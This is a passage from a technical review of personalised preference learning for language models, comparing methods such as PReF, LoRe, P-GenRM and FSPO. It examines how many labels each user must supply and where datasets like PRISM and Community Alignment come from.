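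To test whether the rater IDs mattered, Barreto and colleagues used the same ten labels to fit new weights on the pooled model's own 1,024 features. Accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as without any adaptation. They conclude that features learned without rater IDs don't capture how people differ. That is plausible, but the comparison also increased the number of weights from 32 to 1,024, which would make ten labels much less useful even with good features.

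Adapting to a new user with 30 labels also required training on about 192,000 simulated choices from other people, 3,200 from each of the 60 raters. Few real datasets have nearly that many.

Barreto and colleagues also ran a test with eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on real people's pooled labels, as stand-ins for users. They held out one at a time and gave the system 50 of its choices. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. It could gain less here because each "user" already represented an average of many people's opinions, and Barreto and colleagues had to remove the pairs on which nearly all the "users" agreed.

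### More raters, or more labels from each?

A developer who can pay for 10,000 labels could collect one from each of 10,000 people or 100 from each of 100. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that bears on this choice. It concerns the gap between a model's average loss on the training labels and its average loss over the whole population, with the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $m$ raters give $n$ labels each, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is no larger than

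$$\epsilon=\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

$W$ is how much the loss varies from one label to the next for the same person, averaged over people. $B$ is how much the average loss varies between people. For large $m$ the bound is approximately

$$\epsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)}=\sqrt{2g\left(\frac{W}{mn}+\frac{B}{m}\right)}$$

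In the form on the right, $W$ is divided by the total number of labels, $mn$, so it doesn't matter who supplies them. $B$ is divided only by the number of raters. More labels from the same people don't reduce the $B$ term, because they provide no information about how those people differ from everyone else.

With $W=0.2$, $B=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, $g$ is about 3.69. The full bound is then about 0.014 for 10,000 raters giving one label each, 0.024 for 1,000 raters giving ten each, and 0.075 for 100 raters giving 100 each. Unlimited labels from those 100 raters would lower the bound only to 0.074.

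For a fixed budget, collecting one label per rater minimises the bound, but this doesn't necessarily mean a developer should never ask a rater twice. The bound applies to a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data, whereas a reward-feature model has to learn its features and every rater's weights from the labels. For a model chosen by training, Barreto and colleagues prove a looser bound that also grows with the variety of models training can choose from.

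One label per rater isn't enough to determine that rater's weights. Let $z$ be the features of the output the rater preferred minus those of the one they rejected. Setting $w_u=z$ scores the preferred output higher by $\|z\|^2$, which is positive for almost any features. Useless features would therefore fit all 10,000 labels as perfectly as good ones. Shared features are revealed by correlations between the same person's choices, for example if people who pick the shorter of two recipes also tend to pick the shorter of two emails. To see such a pattern, a developer needs at least two labels from the same person, and in practice many more.

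Barreto and colleagues apply their theory to the whole procedure by treating the fitting of a user's weights as part of the model. Each rater must then supply labels both to fit the weights and to check the result. If that takes 31 labels per rater, 30 to fit and one to check, 10,000 labels cover about 320 raters. The bound suggests recruiting as many raters as possible, provided each can supply enough labels to fit their own weights.

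### Asking more informative questions

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes PReF, a model of the same kind developed at about the same time. Its main addition is a way to choose which pairs the new user sees.

After each answer, PReF adds up what the labels so far have revealed about the user's weights:

$$H=\sum_{s}p_s(1-p_s)\,z_sz_s^{\top}+\beta I$$

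Here $z_s$ is the difference in features between the two outputs of pair $s$, and $p_s$ is the predicted chance that the user prefers the first one. The sum is the same measure of information that determined the number of labels in the previous section. The term $\beta I$ encodes the prior assumption that the weights are small. PReF's uncertainty about a new pair with difference $z$ is proportional to $\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}$, so the best question is one whose two answers differ in the direction where $H$ contains the least information.

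Suppose there are two features, length and humour, and the user has compared ten pairs that differed by one unit in length and not at all in humour. If the choices were close, each pair contributes 0.25 to the entry for length. With $\beta=0.1$, the entries are 2.6 for length and 0.1 for humour, and the uncertainties are 0.62 and 3.16. PReF would so next show the user two answers of similar length, one funny and one serious. It can steer a language model to write both answers, so it doesn't have to find such a pair in a dataset.

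In a test with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The number of features also limits how much the labels can help. With 40 labels per user, using more than six features brought little further improvement.

Learning the features was harder than fitting a new user's weights. Both are unknown and enter the score only as a product, so doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the score unchanged. Training often ended in poor solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues got more stable results by starting from a rough factorisation of the table of raters' choices and penalising large weights. But that table is useful only if several raters have judged the same pairs, which is rare in existing datasets. For PRISM they had to add labels from language models simulating users, about 50 for each prompt.

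A later test of PReF had 28 volunteers each choose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices were used to fit the weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of that answer adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers weren't told about this division. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

This result shows that features derived from simulated users can be of some use to real people, but not how much of the gain came from personalization. Most people may like a certain change to GPT-4o's default style, so an answer adapted to the average volunteer, or to a different volunteer, might also have won more than half of the comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test this.

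### Do the savings survive with real users?

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, differs from PReF and the reward-feature model mainly in requiring each user's weights to be nonnegative and add up to one. In the main experiments, its features were learned combinations of 4,096 frozen features from an existing reward model.

In the original results, LoRe was more accurate than a pooled model for both simulated and real users. Each simulated user mixed the scores of ten reward models in their own proportions. With nine labels from a new simulated user, LoRe reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the pooled model. These comparisons were easy, since each paired the answers the user would rate highest and lowest out of eight. Among real people, LoRe reached 66.2% with 50 labels from each annotator of Reddit summaries, compared with 60.0% for the pooled model, and 71.0% with about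 four labels from each PRISM participant, compared with 61.0%.

*One Adapts to Any* repeated both tests with real users and got very different results. For new users on PRISM, LoRe scored 63.1% and the pooled model 64.2%, whereas LoRe had led by ten points in the original test. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead shrank from six points to less than one (68.6% against 67.8%), mostly because the pooled model did much better than before. The existing reward model, with no further training, also scored about five points higher on the Reddit data in the repeat, which suggests that the two papers prepared the data differently. Any claim about how few labels a person needs therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers trained the pooled model they compare with.

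Poddar and colleagues proposed variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. It too once led but newer methods have since outperformed it, and it is now mostly a baseline for newer work. An encoder network turns all of a user's labelled pairs into one vector, which the reward model receives as an additional input. Training adds noise to the vector so that the reward model also learns sensible scores for users who fall between the known ones. A new user requires no fitting because the encoder computes the vector directly from their labelled pairs.

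VPL soon stops benefiting from more labels. In a comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues with simulated users, answers chosen with VPL beat unpersonalised ones 78% of the time after five labels, 80% after ten and 80% after 20. PReF's rate rose from 77% to 83% and then 85%. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL's vector for a user hardly changed as examples accumulated. Logistic regression avoids this problem because every additional label shifts the fitted weights towards the user's actual ones. The original tests of VPL used the same four simulated raters for training and evaluation, so they didn't show whether it worked for new users. In the repeat on PRISM, VPL scored 64.0% for new users, level with the pooled model.

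### Starting from a better guess

The reward-feature model did worse than a pooled model when a new user gave only five labels. A good starting point should prevent this, since a user whose few labels reveal little would then stay close to what most people like. Meta Reward Modeling, the method *One Adapts to Any* introduces, trains the starting point for exactly this purpose. Each user's reward is again a weighted sum of shared features, of which there are only two. Training repeats three steps:

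1. It gives a known user the shared starting weights, and improves them with a single step of gradient descent on a tenth of that user's labels.
2. It measures the loss of the improved weights on the user's other labels.
3. It changes the starting weights and the shared features so that this loss would have been lower.

One small step from the starting weights has to lead to a good result for many different users, even if those weights aren't the best ones for the average user.

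The method also gives more influence to users it still predicts badly after the step. It multiplies a user's loss $L$ by $\sigma\big((L-\tau)/0.5\big)$, where $\tau$ is a threshold set so that about half of the users lie above it. A loss 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one 0.5 below it gets 0.27. The weighting should help people with unusual tastes, but it can't distinguish them from people who label inconsistently, whose loss is also high but whose labels contain no consistent preference for the model to learn.

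Meta Reward Modeling reached 64.9% accuracy for new users on PRISM, who each supplied labels from about three conversations, and 69.0% on the Reddit summaries, where each new user supplied 50 labels. The pooled model, using the same frozen features, scored 64.2% and 67.8%, which is 0.7 and 1.2 points lower. With features from a newer reward model, Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.2% and 69.6%, but the pooled model's scores don't use those features. Without the trained starting point, Meta Reward Modeling's accuracy on PRISM dropped 1.8 points to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's and below the pooled model's.

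### Three labels in the prompt

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses other people's data in another way. Its reward model is a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that writes out its reasoning. Given a few of the user's past preference pairs in its prompt, the model describes what the user seems to want in the current situation, derives weighted criteria, and uses them to score the candidate answers. The same user can get different criteria when asking for music than when discussing moral responsibility. Training doesn't fit any of the model's parameters to an individual user.

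Other people's labels teach the model how to infer a user's criteria from their choices. Training starts with examples of this reasoning that were written by OpenAI's o3 and led to the right choice. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for picking the answer the user preferred and for inferring criteria that match what the user had said they wanted. The last stage adds increasingly difficult pairs.

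Zhang and colleagues tested how accuracy changed with the number of labelled pairs each user supplied, using 131 real users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. Accuracy was 59.8% with one pair, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. They suggest that it takes at least three choices for a consistent pattern to emerge. The difference between three and four pairs is much smaller than the standard errors of nearly two points. They didn't report results for ten or 20 pairs, so the evidence that accuracy levels off covers only three and four pairs.

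A pooled reward model of the same size scored 67.2% on these users, better than P-GenRM with one or two pairs. As with the reward-feature model, using so little personal data was worse than using none. With three pairs, P-GenRM led by 5.5 points, the largest lead in this group of tests with real users, but the benchmark's creators had chosen users and questions they considered "highly personalizable". On PRISM, P-GenRM led by 2 points, 65.3% to 63.3%.

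P-GenRM can also use similar users' data when it scores answers. Zhang and colleagues sorted users' inferred preferences into 50 clusters. For each new request, the model scores the answers several times from the user's own pairs and again from the pairs of the most similar users in the cluster, then averages the results. On Chatbot Arena, 16 scorings from the user's own pairs reached 73.9% accuracy. Adding eight from similar users raised this to 75.9%, but increasing the number of similar users to 16 reduced it to 72.6%. With 32 scorings from the user's own pairs alone, accuracy was 75.6%. Eight similar users alone gave 66.9%, slightly less than the pooled model. Other users' labels were very valuable for training the model but only marginally useful as a substitute for the user's own.

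### The number of labels in each test

The table lists the results for new users. The last column shows how a model trained on everyone's pooled labels did in the same test.

| Method | Labels from each new user | Type of user | Result | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | 5 | Simulated, 13 text properties | 58.9% of choices predicted | 62.6% |
| Reward-feature model | 10 | Same | 70.5% predicted | 62.6% |
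| Reward-feature model | 30 | Same | 76.6% predicted | 62.6% |
| LoRe | 9 | Simulated, mixtures of ten reward models | 93.3% predicted | 86.4% |
| VPL | 10 | Simulated, two stated preferences each | Won 80% against unpersonalised answers | Not in this comparison |
| PReF | 10 | Same as for VPL | Won 83% against unpersonalised answers | Not in this comparison |
| PReF | 15 | 28 volunteers | Won 67% against GPT-4o | Not tested |
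| P-GenRM | 3 | 131 Chatbot Arena users | 72.7% predicted | 67.2% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | About 3 conversations' worth | PRISM participants | 64.9% predicted | 64.2% |
| LoRe, repeated | 50 | Reddit summary annotators | 68.6% predicted | 67.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 50 | Same annotators | 69.0% predicted | 67.8% |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Some measure how often a model predicts a choice between two existing answers. Others measure how often somebody prefers a newly written answer, which can be high just because the competing answer is weak. The pairs also differ in difficulty, as the pooled model's range from 63% to 86% shows. A perfect model could reach 100% on simulated users who apply a formula, because they never contradict themselves, but real people are inconsistent, so the ceiling for them is well below that. The methods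 also had very different amounts of data from other people. The reward-feature model had about 192,000 labels from other raters and LoRe's simulated test had 45,000, but the 20 known annotators in the Reddit test supplied only 2,000.

Comparing each result with the pooled model in the same row is safer. Real users who supplied 50 labels gained about one point, and those who supplied three pairs in a different test gained five, so the number of labels doesn't determine the size of the gain. How much the users disagree with one another probably matters more.

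### How much of a private adapter is personal?

All of these methods share the reward model across users. The adapters that change how a language model writes could also be shared. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) examined adapters trained separately for different users with OPPU. If the adapters have much in common, most of what each one stores is redundant.

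They took the adapters of one group of users and found the 32 directions, out of 4,096, in which those adapters changed the model's outputs most. They then measured how much of the change in other users' adapters lay in the same directions. On four tasks, the 32 directions captured between 54% and 68% of the other adapters' update energy (the sum of the squared changes), compared with 0.8% for 32 random directions.

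Not all of this common structure concerns personal taste. When Sui and colleagues repeated the analysis with random groupings of the data in place of real users, the shared directions still captured a substantial part of the energy, though 14 to 21 percentage points less. Energy is also a poor measure of usefulness. In a related analysis of two tasks, an eight-dimensional space captured 13% and 17% of the energy in the corrections needed for new requests, but kept 35% and 29% of the benefit that a user's history provided. The small part of an adapter outside the shared directions could therefore matter more or less than its size suggests.

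They also found that a single fixed adapter doesn't suit every kind of personalization. Directions that helped with one of a user's requests were more likely to help with that user's other requests than with someone else's, but most of the variation was still between requests from the same person (83% for film tagging and 61% for sorting news articles).

Their method, LINEUP, follows from these findings. It trains a bank of 32 small adapters on many users' data. For a new user, a shared network reads the user's history and picks out the relevant adapters, and the current request then determines which four to use and in what proportions. On top of this, LINEUP corrects the model's internal state $h$ in several layers:

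$$h'=h+a\,V\hat c_u$$

All users share the matrix $V$, and $a$ controls where in the text the correction applies. Only the eight numbers in $\hat c_u$ are specific to each user. A shared network estimates them from the user's history, and training then refines them. In the same experiments, each user's private OPPU adapter had 4.19 million parameters. For 1,024 users, LINEUP would need 151 megabytes and OPPU 8.6 gigabytes, including everything shared.

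On Llama 2 7B, LINEUP did better than OPPU on all six tasks. Its film-tagging accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 61.9% for OPPU and 47.0% for a model with no personalisation. With one past record from each new user, LINEUP sorted 80.6% of news articles correctly, compared with 79.3% for OPPU and 78.3% without personalisation. With each user's full history, LINEUP's accuracy rose to 82.2%.

In film tagging, however, the eight numbers added little to LINEUP's accuracy. LINEUP reached 63.4% without any correction to the internal state, 63.9% with the eight numbers estimated from the history, and 64.5% after training refined them. Training them therefore added 0.6 of the 17.5 points that LINEUP gained over the unpersonalised model. Nearly all the rest came from using the history to select shared adapters. When LINEUP chose its candidates at random instead, accuracy without the correction fell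 to 49.7%. A system that uses LINEUP must therefore store each user's history, or at least the 32 relevance scores computed from it, as well as the 16 bytes for the eight numbers.

LINEUP was tested on LaMP, so it learned from users' histories rather than preference pairs. The experiments show that each user needs very few parameters of their own, but they don't show how many preference labels it would take to fit those parameters.

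### Whom sharing fails

Shared features describe the differences between the people who supplied the training data. Suppose none of them cared about alliteration, but a new user loves it. Nothing in their data would have led training to produce a feature for alliteration, so no setting of the new user's weights can express this taste. The fit treats choices that depend on alliteration as noise, or attributes them to another feature that happened to differ in the same pairs.

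More labels from a user can't make up for qualities that the shared features miss. If those qualities account for half of the variation in the user's score gaps, a model with perfectly fitted weights would still predict only 75% of the user's choices, assuming that the gaps are normally distributed and the user is completely consistent. If they account for three quarters of the variation, the model would predict 67%. A large private model could eventually learn such a user's taste, so sharing helps most with the first few labels and can become a limitation later.

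Some methods can serve users with unusual tastes well. A reward-feature model or PReF can give a feature a negative weight, so it can fit someone who wants long answers even if all the raters preferred short ones to varying degrees. LoRe's weights can't be negative, and it must represent each user as a mix of the basic types it has learned. This makes its fits steadier when labels are scarce, but it can't fit anyone whose tastes are more extreme than those types.

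Barreto and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by drawing the raters and the new users from populations with different shares of likes and dislikes. The mismatch made the reward-feature model less accurate, but it reduced the pooled model's accuracy much more. Both populations still cared about the same 13 properties, so the training data contained the features the new users needed.

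Evidence about real people is harder to interpret. *One Adapts to Any* reports that for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, even Meta Reward Modeling was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Luck could explain much of this. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user, and each user had ten test pairs, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%. Accuracy also fell sharply for the worst-served Reddit annotators, and luck matters much less there because each had nearly 1,900 test pairs. But a tenth of the 20 new annotators is only two people, and the results don't show whether they had unusual tastes or labeled inconsistently.

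Zhang and colleagues measured P-GenRM's accuracy for groups of users instead of individuals. Across 50 clusters of PRISM users, accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%. The average over clusters was almost the same as the average over all test pairs, so small groups did about as well as large ones. This is reassuring for minorities who appear in the training data, but it provides little evidence about how well the method would work for a person who resembles none of the clusters, because the method assigns everyone to the nearest cluster, however distant.

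A system can accommodate such people by giving each user a small component that doesn't depend on other users' data, as PLUME does with its additional rank-4 adapter. That component needs more of the user's own data because it can't learn from anyone else's. LINEUP's eight numbers don't serve this purpose because they can only combine corrections learned from other users.

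## Where do user-specific annotations come from?

User-specific annotations come from paid annotators, from people who rate answers while using a product, and from language models that simulate users. Few public datasets are suitable for training personalized models, as Kirk and colleagues note in PRISM-X, and some don't identify who gave each label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 169,352 comparisons by 115 people in HH, a widely used dataset. Each person made nearly 1,500 comparisons on average, but the published data don't show which ones came from the same person. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), HelpSteer2's creators first released only the mean of five annotators' scores and added the individual scores later.

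### What anonymous labels can't reveal

Knowing which user gave each annotation matters even to a developer who wants a single model for everyone. A natural aim for such a model is to give the answers with the highest average score across users. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that if users differ, no amount of anonymous preference data is enough to identify those answers.

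A small example shows why. In one population, everybody scores answer A higher than answer B by 0.2. In another, three quarters of people score A higher by 1, and the rest score B higher by 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both populations choose A equally often:

$$\sigma(0.2)\approx 0.55\approx 0.75\,\sigma(1)+0.25\,\sigma(-5)$$

If the labels are anonymous, the two populations produce the same data, yet A's average score is 0.2 higher than B's in the first population and 0.5 lower in the second.

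Linking two labels from each person distinguishes the two populations. If everyone makes the choice twice, independently, 30% of the first population pick A both times, compared with 40% of the second. Shirali and colleagues use such linked labels to estimate how much people differ, then approximately correct the DPO loss. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed for a correct ranking grows with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average score between two of the ranked options. In one of their simulations, a method that randomly varies the number of repeats used no more than 2.24 comparisons on average. However, the proof assumes that repeats are independent, and people remember their recent answers.

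*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows how bad the result can be without linked labels. It considers users who each label one pair and who value answers between 0 and 1. If a user who finds one answer perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect one 99.3% of the time, then for any training method, some population gets only about 40% of the average value it could have had. This is a worst case built for the proof, not an estimate for real users.

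All of these results depend on inferring how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. In the example, the people who prefer B outweigh a majority three times their size because they pick B more than 99% of the time. But someone can be just as consistent about a trivial matter, such as British spelling, so the average score is a debatable target. Personal training needs a record of who made each choice whether or not the average score is the right target, because both a user's own weights and the shared features have to be learned from choices known to come from the same person.

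### Labels from real people

PRISM, which several earlier tests used, is the best-known dataset that links each rating to a pseudonymous ID. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through a crowdwork site in late 2023. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. Each then held about six conversations, two on any subject, two on their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to rate at every later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 46 ratings per person.

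PRISM can show how people with different backgrounds react to language models on subjects where they are likely to disagree. It can also show whether people's stated wishes predict their ratings, and Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two. But the participants wrote their own prompts, so the dataset can't show how different people judge the same answers. Six conversations also cover very little of what someone might use a model for. The answers came from 2023 models told to write no more than 50 words, and all the participants wrote in English.

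The answers may also be too similar. Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind P-GenRM) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers written to reflect opposing values. For example, one answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer religious comfort and another secular advice. People's choices varied widely, but 21 language models nearly always gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of these sets of four contained any that reflected traditional values.

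Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters for training by relabelling PRISM's opening answers. GPT-4o always picked the answer closer to one chosen value, so the labels were far more consistent than a person's would be. Llama models fine-tuned on these labels still barely moved towards that value, winning close to half of their comparisons with the original model. The researchers then had one model write four answers to each prompt at once, with an instruction to represent diverse values. Fine-tuning on those answers raised the win rate to between 70% and 90%. The test shows that a model learns little from a known person's labels, even accurate ones, if the answers don't differ in anything that person cares about. Because GPT-4o also judged the results, the test doesn't show that people would like them.

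Zhang and colleagues used the same instruction to build a dataset called Community Alignment. In it, 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons, each a choice among four answers. The median person made 67, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can observe disagreement directly. The annotators were paid workers who went through training and attention checks, so they may judge more carefully than ordinary users.

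The Reddit summary dataset, often called TL;DR, instead has only about 40 annotators, who labeled an average of some 3,750 pairs each. With that many labels per person, researchers can measure a model's accuracy for one person precisely, or test how it grows as that person supplies more labels. But 40 people can't represent how tastes vary across a population. The dataset also covers only summarization, and someone's taste in summaries may not predict how they like to receive medical advice or jokes.

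### Labels from simulated users

Simulated users can supply any number of labels, and the researcher knows their true preferences. *PersonalLLM* (2024) creates them by mixing the scores of existing reward models in random proportions, as LoRe's test does. Researchers can use such data to test whether a method recovers hidden preferences and how its accuracy changes with thousands of users, but not whether real tastes take this form. Methods such as LoRe also model each user as a weighted mix, so their assumption is correct for these simulated users. The simulated users also can't have tastes that none of the original reward models captured.

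In the Personalized Soups data, GPT-4 judged answers by one written preference at a time. The data can show whether a method keeps opposed preferences apart, but not whether it can discover a preference that nobody has stated. PERSONA's simulated people have fuller profiles, so it can test whether a model adapts to a detailed description, but each label is a language model's guess about what such a person would choose. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o's guesses matched individual participants' judgements much less closely than the participants' own repeated answers did.

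### How much time the user has to give

At an assumed 20 seconds per comparison, 30 comparisons take 10 minutes and 100 take 33 minutes. The average Reddit annotator's 3,750 pairs would take 21 hours. A dataset of 100,000, which is smaller than HH, would take one person about 556 hours, or 14 working weeks. A willing user could therefore supply enough labels for the methods that need 3 to 50, but not enough to replace a pooled dataset.

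Twenty seconds is optimistic for text, because someone reading 240 words a minute gets through only 80 words in that time, less than two full-length PRISM answers. Two 250-word answers take about two minutes to read, so 30 comparisons take about an hour and 100 take about three and a half hours. PRISM's participants spent 70 minutes on average, or about 90 seconds per rating, but that includes completing the survey, writing prompts and giving written feedback.

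The burden also depends on how the system chooses its questions. A fixed questionnaire, such as FaST's, lets developers compare people directly, but its options may include nothing a particular user likes. Adaptive questions require fewer answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues found with PReF, but the system must first learn from other people what to ask about.

Ratings given during normal use take little extra time, and they concern things the user wants to know. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies the labels people give when a chatbot such as ChatGPT shows them two answers and asks which is better. Some users click without reading. Employers of paid annotators can detect this by including questions with known answers or by repeating a question, but a chatbot company doesn't control what its users ask and can't make them answer twice. The paper instead estimates each user's attentiveness from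 the labels themselves and uses that estimate to filter the training data.

Another problem is that most people rate very few answers. Aiyer and Shao point out that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Each vote may also be less informative if a chatbot draws both answers from the same model. In PRISM, answers from the same model were more alike than answers from different models, and people gave them closer scores.

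Systems can also infer preferences from behaviour, such as how users edit a draft or whether they continue a conversation. This requires no effort from the user, but the signals are ambiguous, since someone who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or annoyed. Participants in PRISM-X also viewed such inference less favourably than being asked about their preferences.

### FSPO: training on simulated users for real ones

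If real users supply so few labels, a developer could train on simulated users first and ask each real user for only a handful. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that this can work. Its method, few-shot preference optimisation, trains a single model, with no user-specific weights, to answer a new question using a few of the user's labelled pairs in its prompt.

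The main dataset, Roleplay, has 1,500 simulated users with different ages, genders and locations. Singh and colleagues wanted them to be varied, so that a real person would resemble some combination of them, and consistent, so that a few labels would reveal something about the rest. They built the data in four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote questions that anyone might ask, such as what to do at the weekend, and questions that suit people with a particular trait, such as retirement questions for older people.
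2. For each question, a language model listed different viewpoints, and several models then wrote answers from those viewpoints. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between answers to the same question fell to 0.71, compared with 0.94 when one small model simply answered repeatedly.
3. GPT-4o checked whether each user's profile was detailed enough to settle a choice. If a profile didn't mention diet, for example, the same user might prefer vegan recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in another. In such cases GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a matching fact to the profile.
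4. GPT-4o labelled all the pairs using the finished profiles. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded any pair on which the order changed its choice.

Step 3 made the labels much more consistent. Their average entropy, a measure of unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, equivalent to going from a labeller that gives its usual answer 66% of the time to one that does so 97% of the time. The random choices also made the profiles less stereotyped. However, a profile assembled partly at random may lack the connections between tastes that real people have, which the model needs to infer much from a few choices. The researchers also regenerated data when simulated users disagreed with one another too much, so they partly determined the amount of disagreement.

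Training repeatedly draws a user, puts some of that user's labelled pairs in the prompt, and updates the model on another pair from the same user. After a first stage that simply raises the probability of preferred answers, the main version minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

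where $x$ contains the example pairs as well as the new question. This loss comes from a method called IPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin $h$ grows, whereas this one is lowest at a fixed margin, such as 5 for $\beta=0.1$. An extended version of FSPO first writes a description of the user based on the example pairs, and then answers with that description in view. Singh and colleagues trained it to prefer descriptions closer to the simulated user's real profile.

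The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the original model's for simulated users not included in training, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's pairs in its prompt | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| IPO on pooled labels | 72.4% |
| FSPO with 1 pair | 65.7% |
| FSPO with 2 pairs | 69.3% |
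| FSPO with 4 pairs | 72.1% |
| FSPO with 8 pairs | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model with the user's true profile | 90.9% |

FSPO did no better than pooled training with four pairs or fewer, but it led by about 10 points with eight. Having the model write a description of the user brought it almost level with a model that had the true profile. Prompting the original model with the same kind of examples worked much less well, so the training mattered. All 1,500 users were simulated, although the paper calls them "real users" at one point.

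Singh and colleagues then tested the model on 50 real people, recruited evenly across genders and continents. Each person labelled nine pairs and chose between two new answers to each of 11 other questions. The researchers kept the two answers similar in length, formatting and number of viewpoints. Participants preferred FSPO's answers in 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on the varied answers without personalisation.

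A model that learned from simulated users can therefore write answers that real people prefer. It is less clear that personalisation was the reason, because the human test, like PReF's test with volunteers, didn't include a model trained on pooled preferences. Such a model beat the original 72% of the time with simulated users, so general preference training might also have won about 68% of the time with real ones. Most of the questions were requests for recommendations, where differences in taste are harmless, and Singh and colleagues deliberately left out politics and values.

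Singh and colleagues also trained FSPO on PRISM's real labels, and report that it predicted 82.8% of choices correctly for held-out users, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. P-GenRM and Meta Reward Modeling each reached only about 65% on PRISM, at most two points above their pooled models. Singh and colleagues give few details of their FSPO test. The task would have been much easier if, for instance, the example pairs came from the same conversation as the pair to predict. The 21-point lead needs to be replicated before it can outweigh the other results.

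### Is enough personal data feasible?

Singh and colleagues turned to simulation because they consider large-scale collection from real people too expensive and unreliable. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) addresses a more general objection, that nobody could build a dataset covering enough people and situations to make personal training work. Gârbacea replies that data collection is "a design problem with tractable solutions", and argues that developers don't need exhaustive labels because models can adapt from a few examples, choose informative questions and reuse existing opinion surveys. But Gârbacea concedes that comprehensive coverage is economically infeasible "under current paradigms", since even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements.

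The reply is convincing that labeling places little burden on each user. Several methods use 50 labels or fewer, which takes at most about 17 minutes at 20 seconds per label, or under two hours if the answers are long. The reply is less convincing about what those labels can achieve, since the gains for real users in such tests have mostly been small. Some of its evidence also concerns other kinds of data. The LaMP benchmark that Gârbacea cites contains users' histories rather than preference labels. Opinion surveys record people's views on public questions, not how they like a model to answer, and even PRISM's survey, which covered those preferences directly, predicted ratings poorly.

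Collecting the shared data is expensive, but a company can afford it. If 10,000 people made 100 comparisons each, they would produce a million comparisons in about 5,600 hours of work. That would cost £50,000 at PRISM's rate of £9 an hour, or between $156,000 and $500,000 at the $28 to $90 an hour that Community Alignment's annotators earned. Comparing long answers would cost about six times as much. A chatbot company can also ask its users to compare answers and link the labels to their accounts without paying anyone, although outside researchers may never see those labels.

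Paying for more labels doesn't easily solve the coverage problem. A million comparisons would still miss rare tastes and many subjects, and people's preferences change after they give their labels. Simulated users can fill some of these gaps before a product has real users, and Singh and colleagues suggest adding real labels as they arrive. But a simulator can only supply tastes that its designers or its language model can describe, and it may be least accurate for the people whom pooled training serves worst.

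## When does personal training beat pooled training, and what does it damage?

In theory, personal training helps most when people disagree with one another but each person is consistent. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Personalization Meets Reality* by comparing eight methods on three datasets. They used Llama 2 7B, which dates from 2023 and is now very old, so the differences between methods matter more than the accuracy figures. Two of the datasets, P-SOUPS (the Personalized Soups data) and PersonalLLM, contain simulated users. The third, TL;DR, contains real choices between Reddit summaries, made by the five annotators who labelled the most.

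### How much room there is for personalisation

Dong and colleagues describe each dataset with three measures. Disagreement is the share of preference pairs where at least one user chose differently from the others, and a stricter version counts only pairs where at least 30% of users opposed the majority. Consistency is how reliably a user would make the same choice again. Agreement with the majority is how often a user's choices match the majority vote, and anyone below 50% counts as a minority user.

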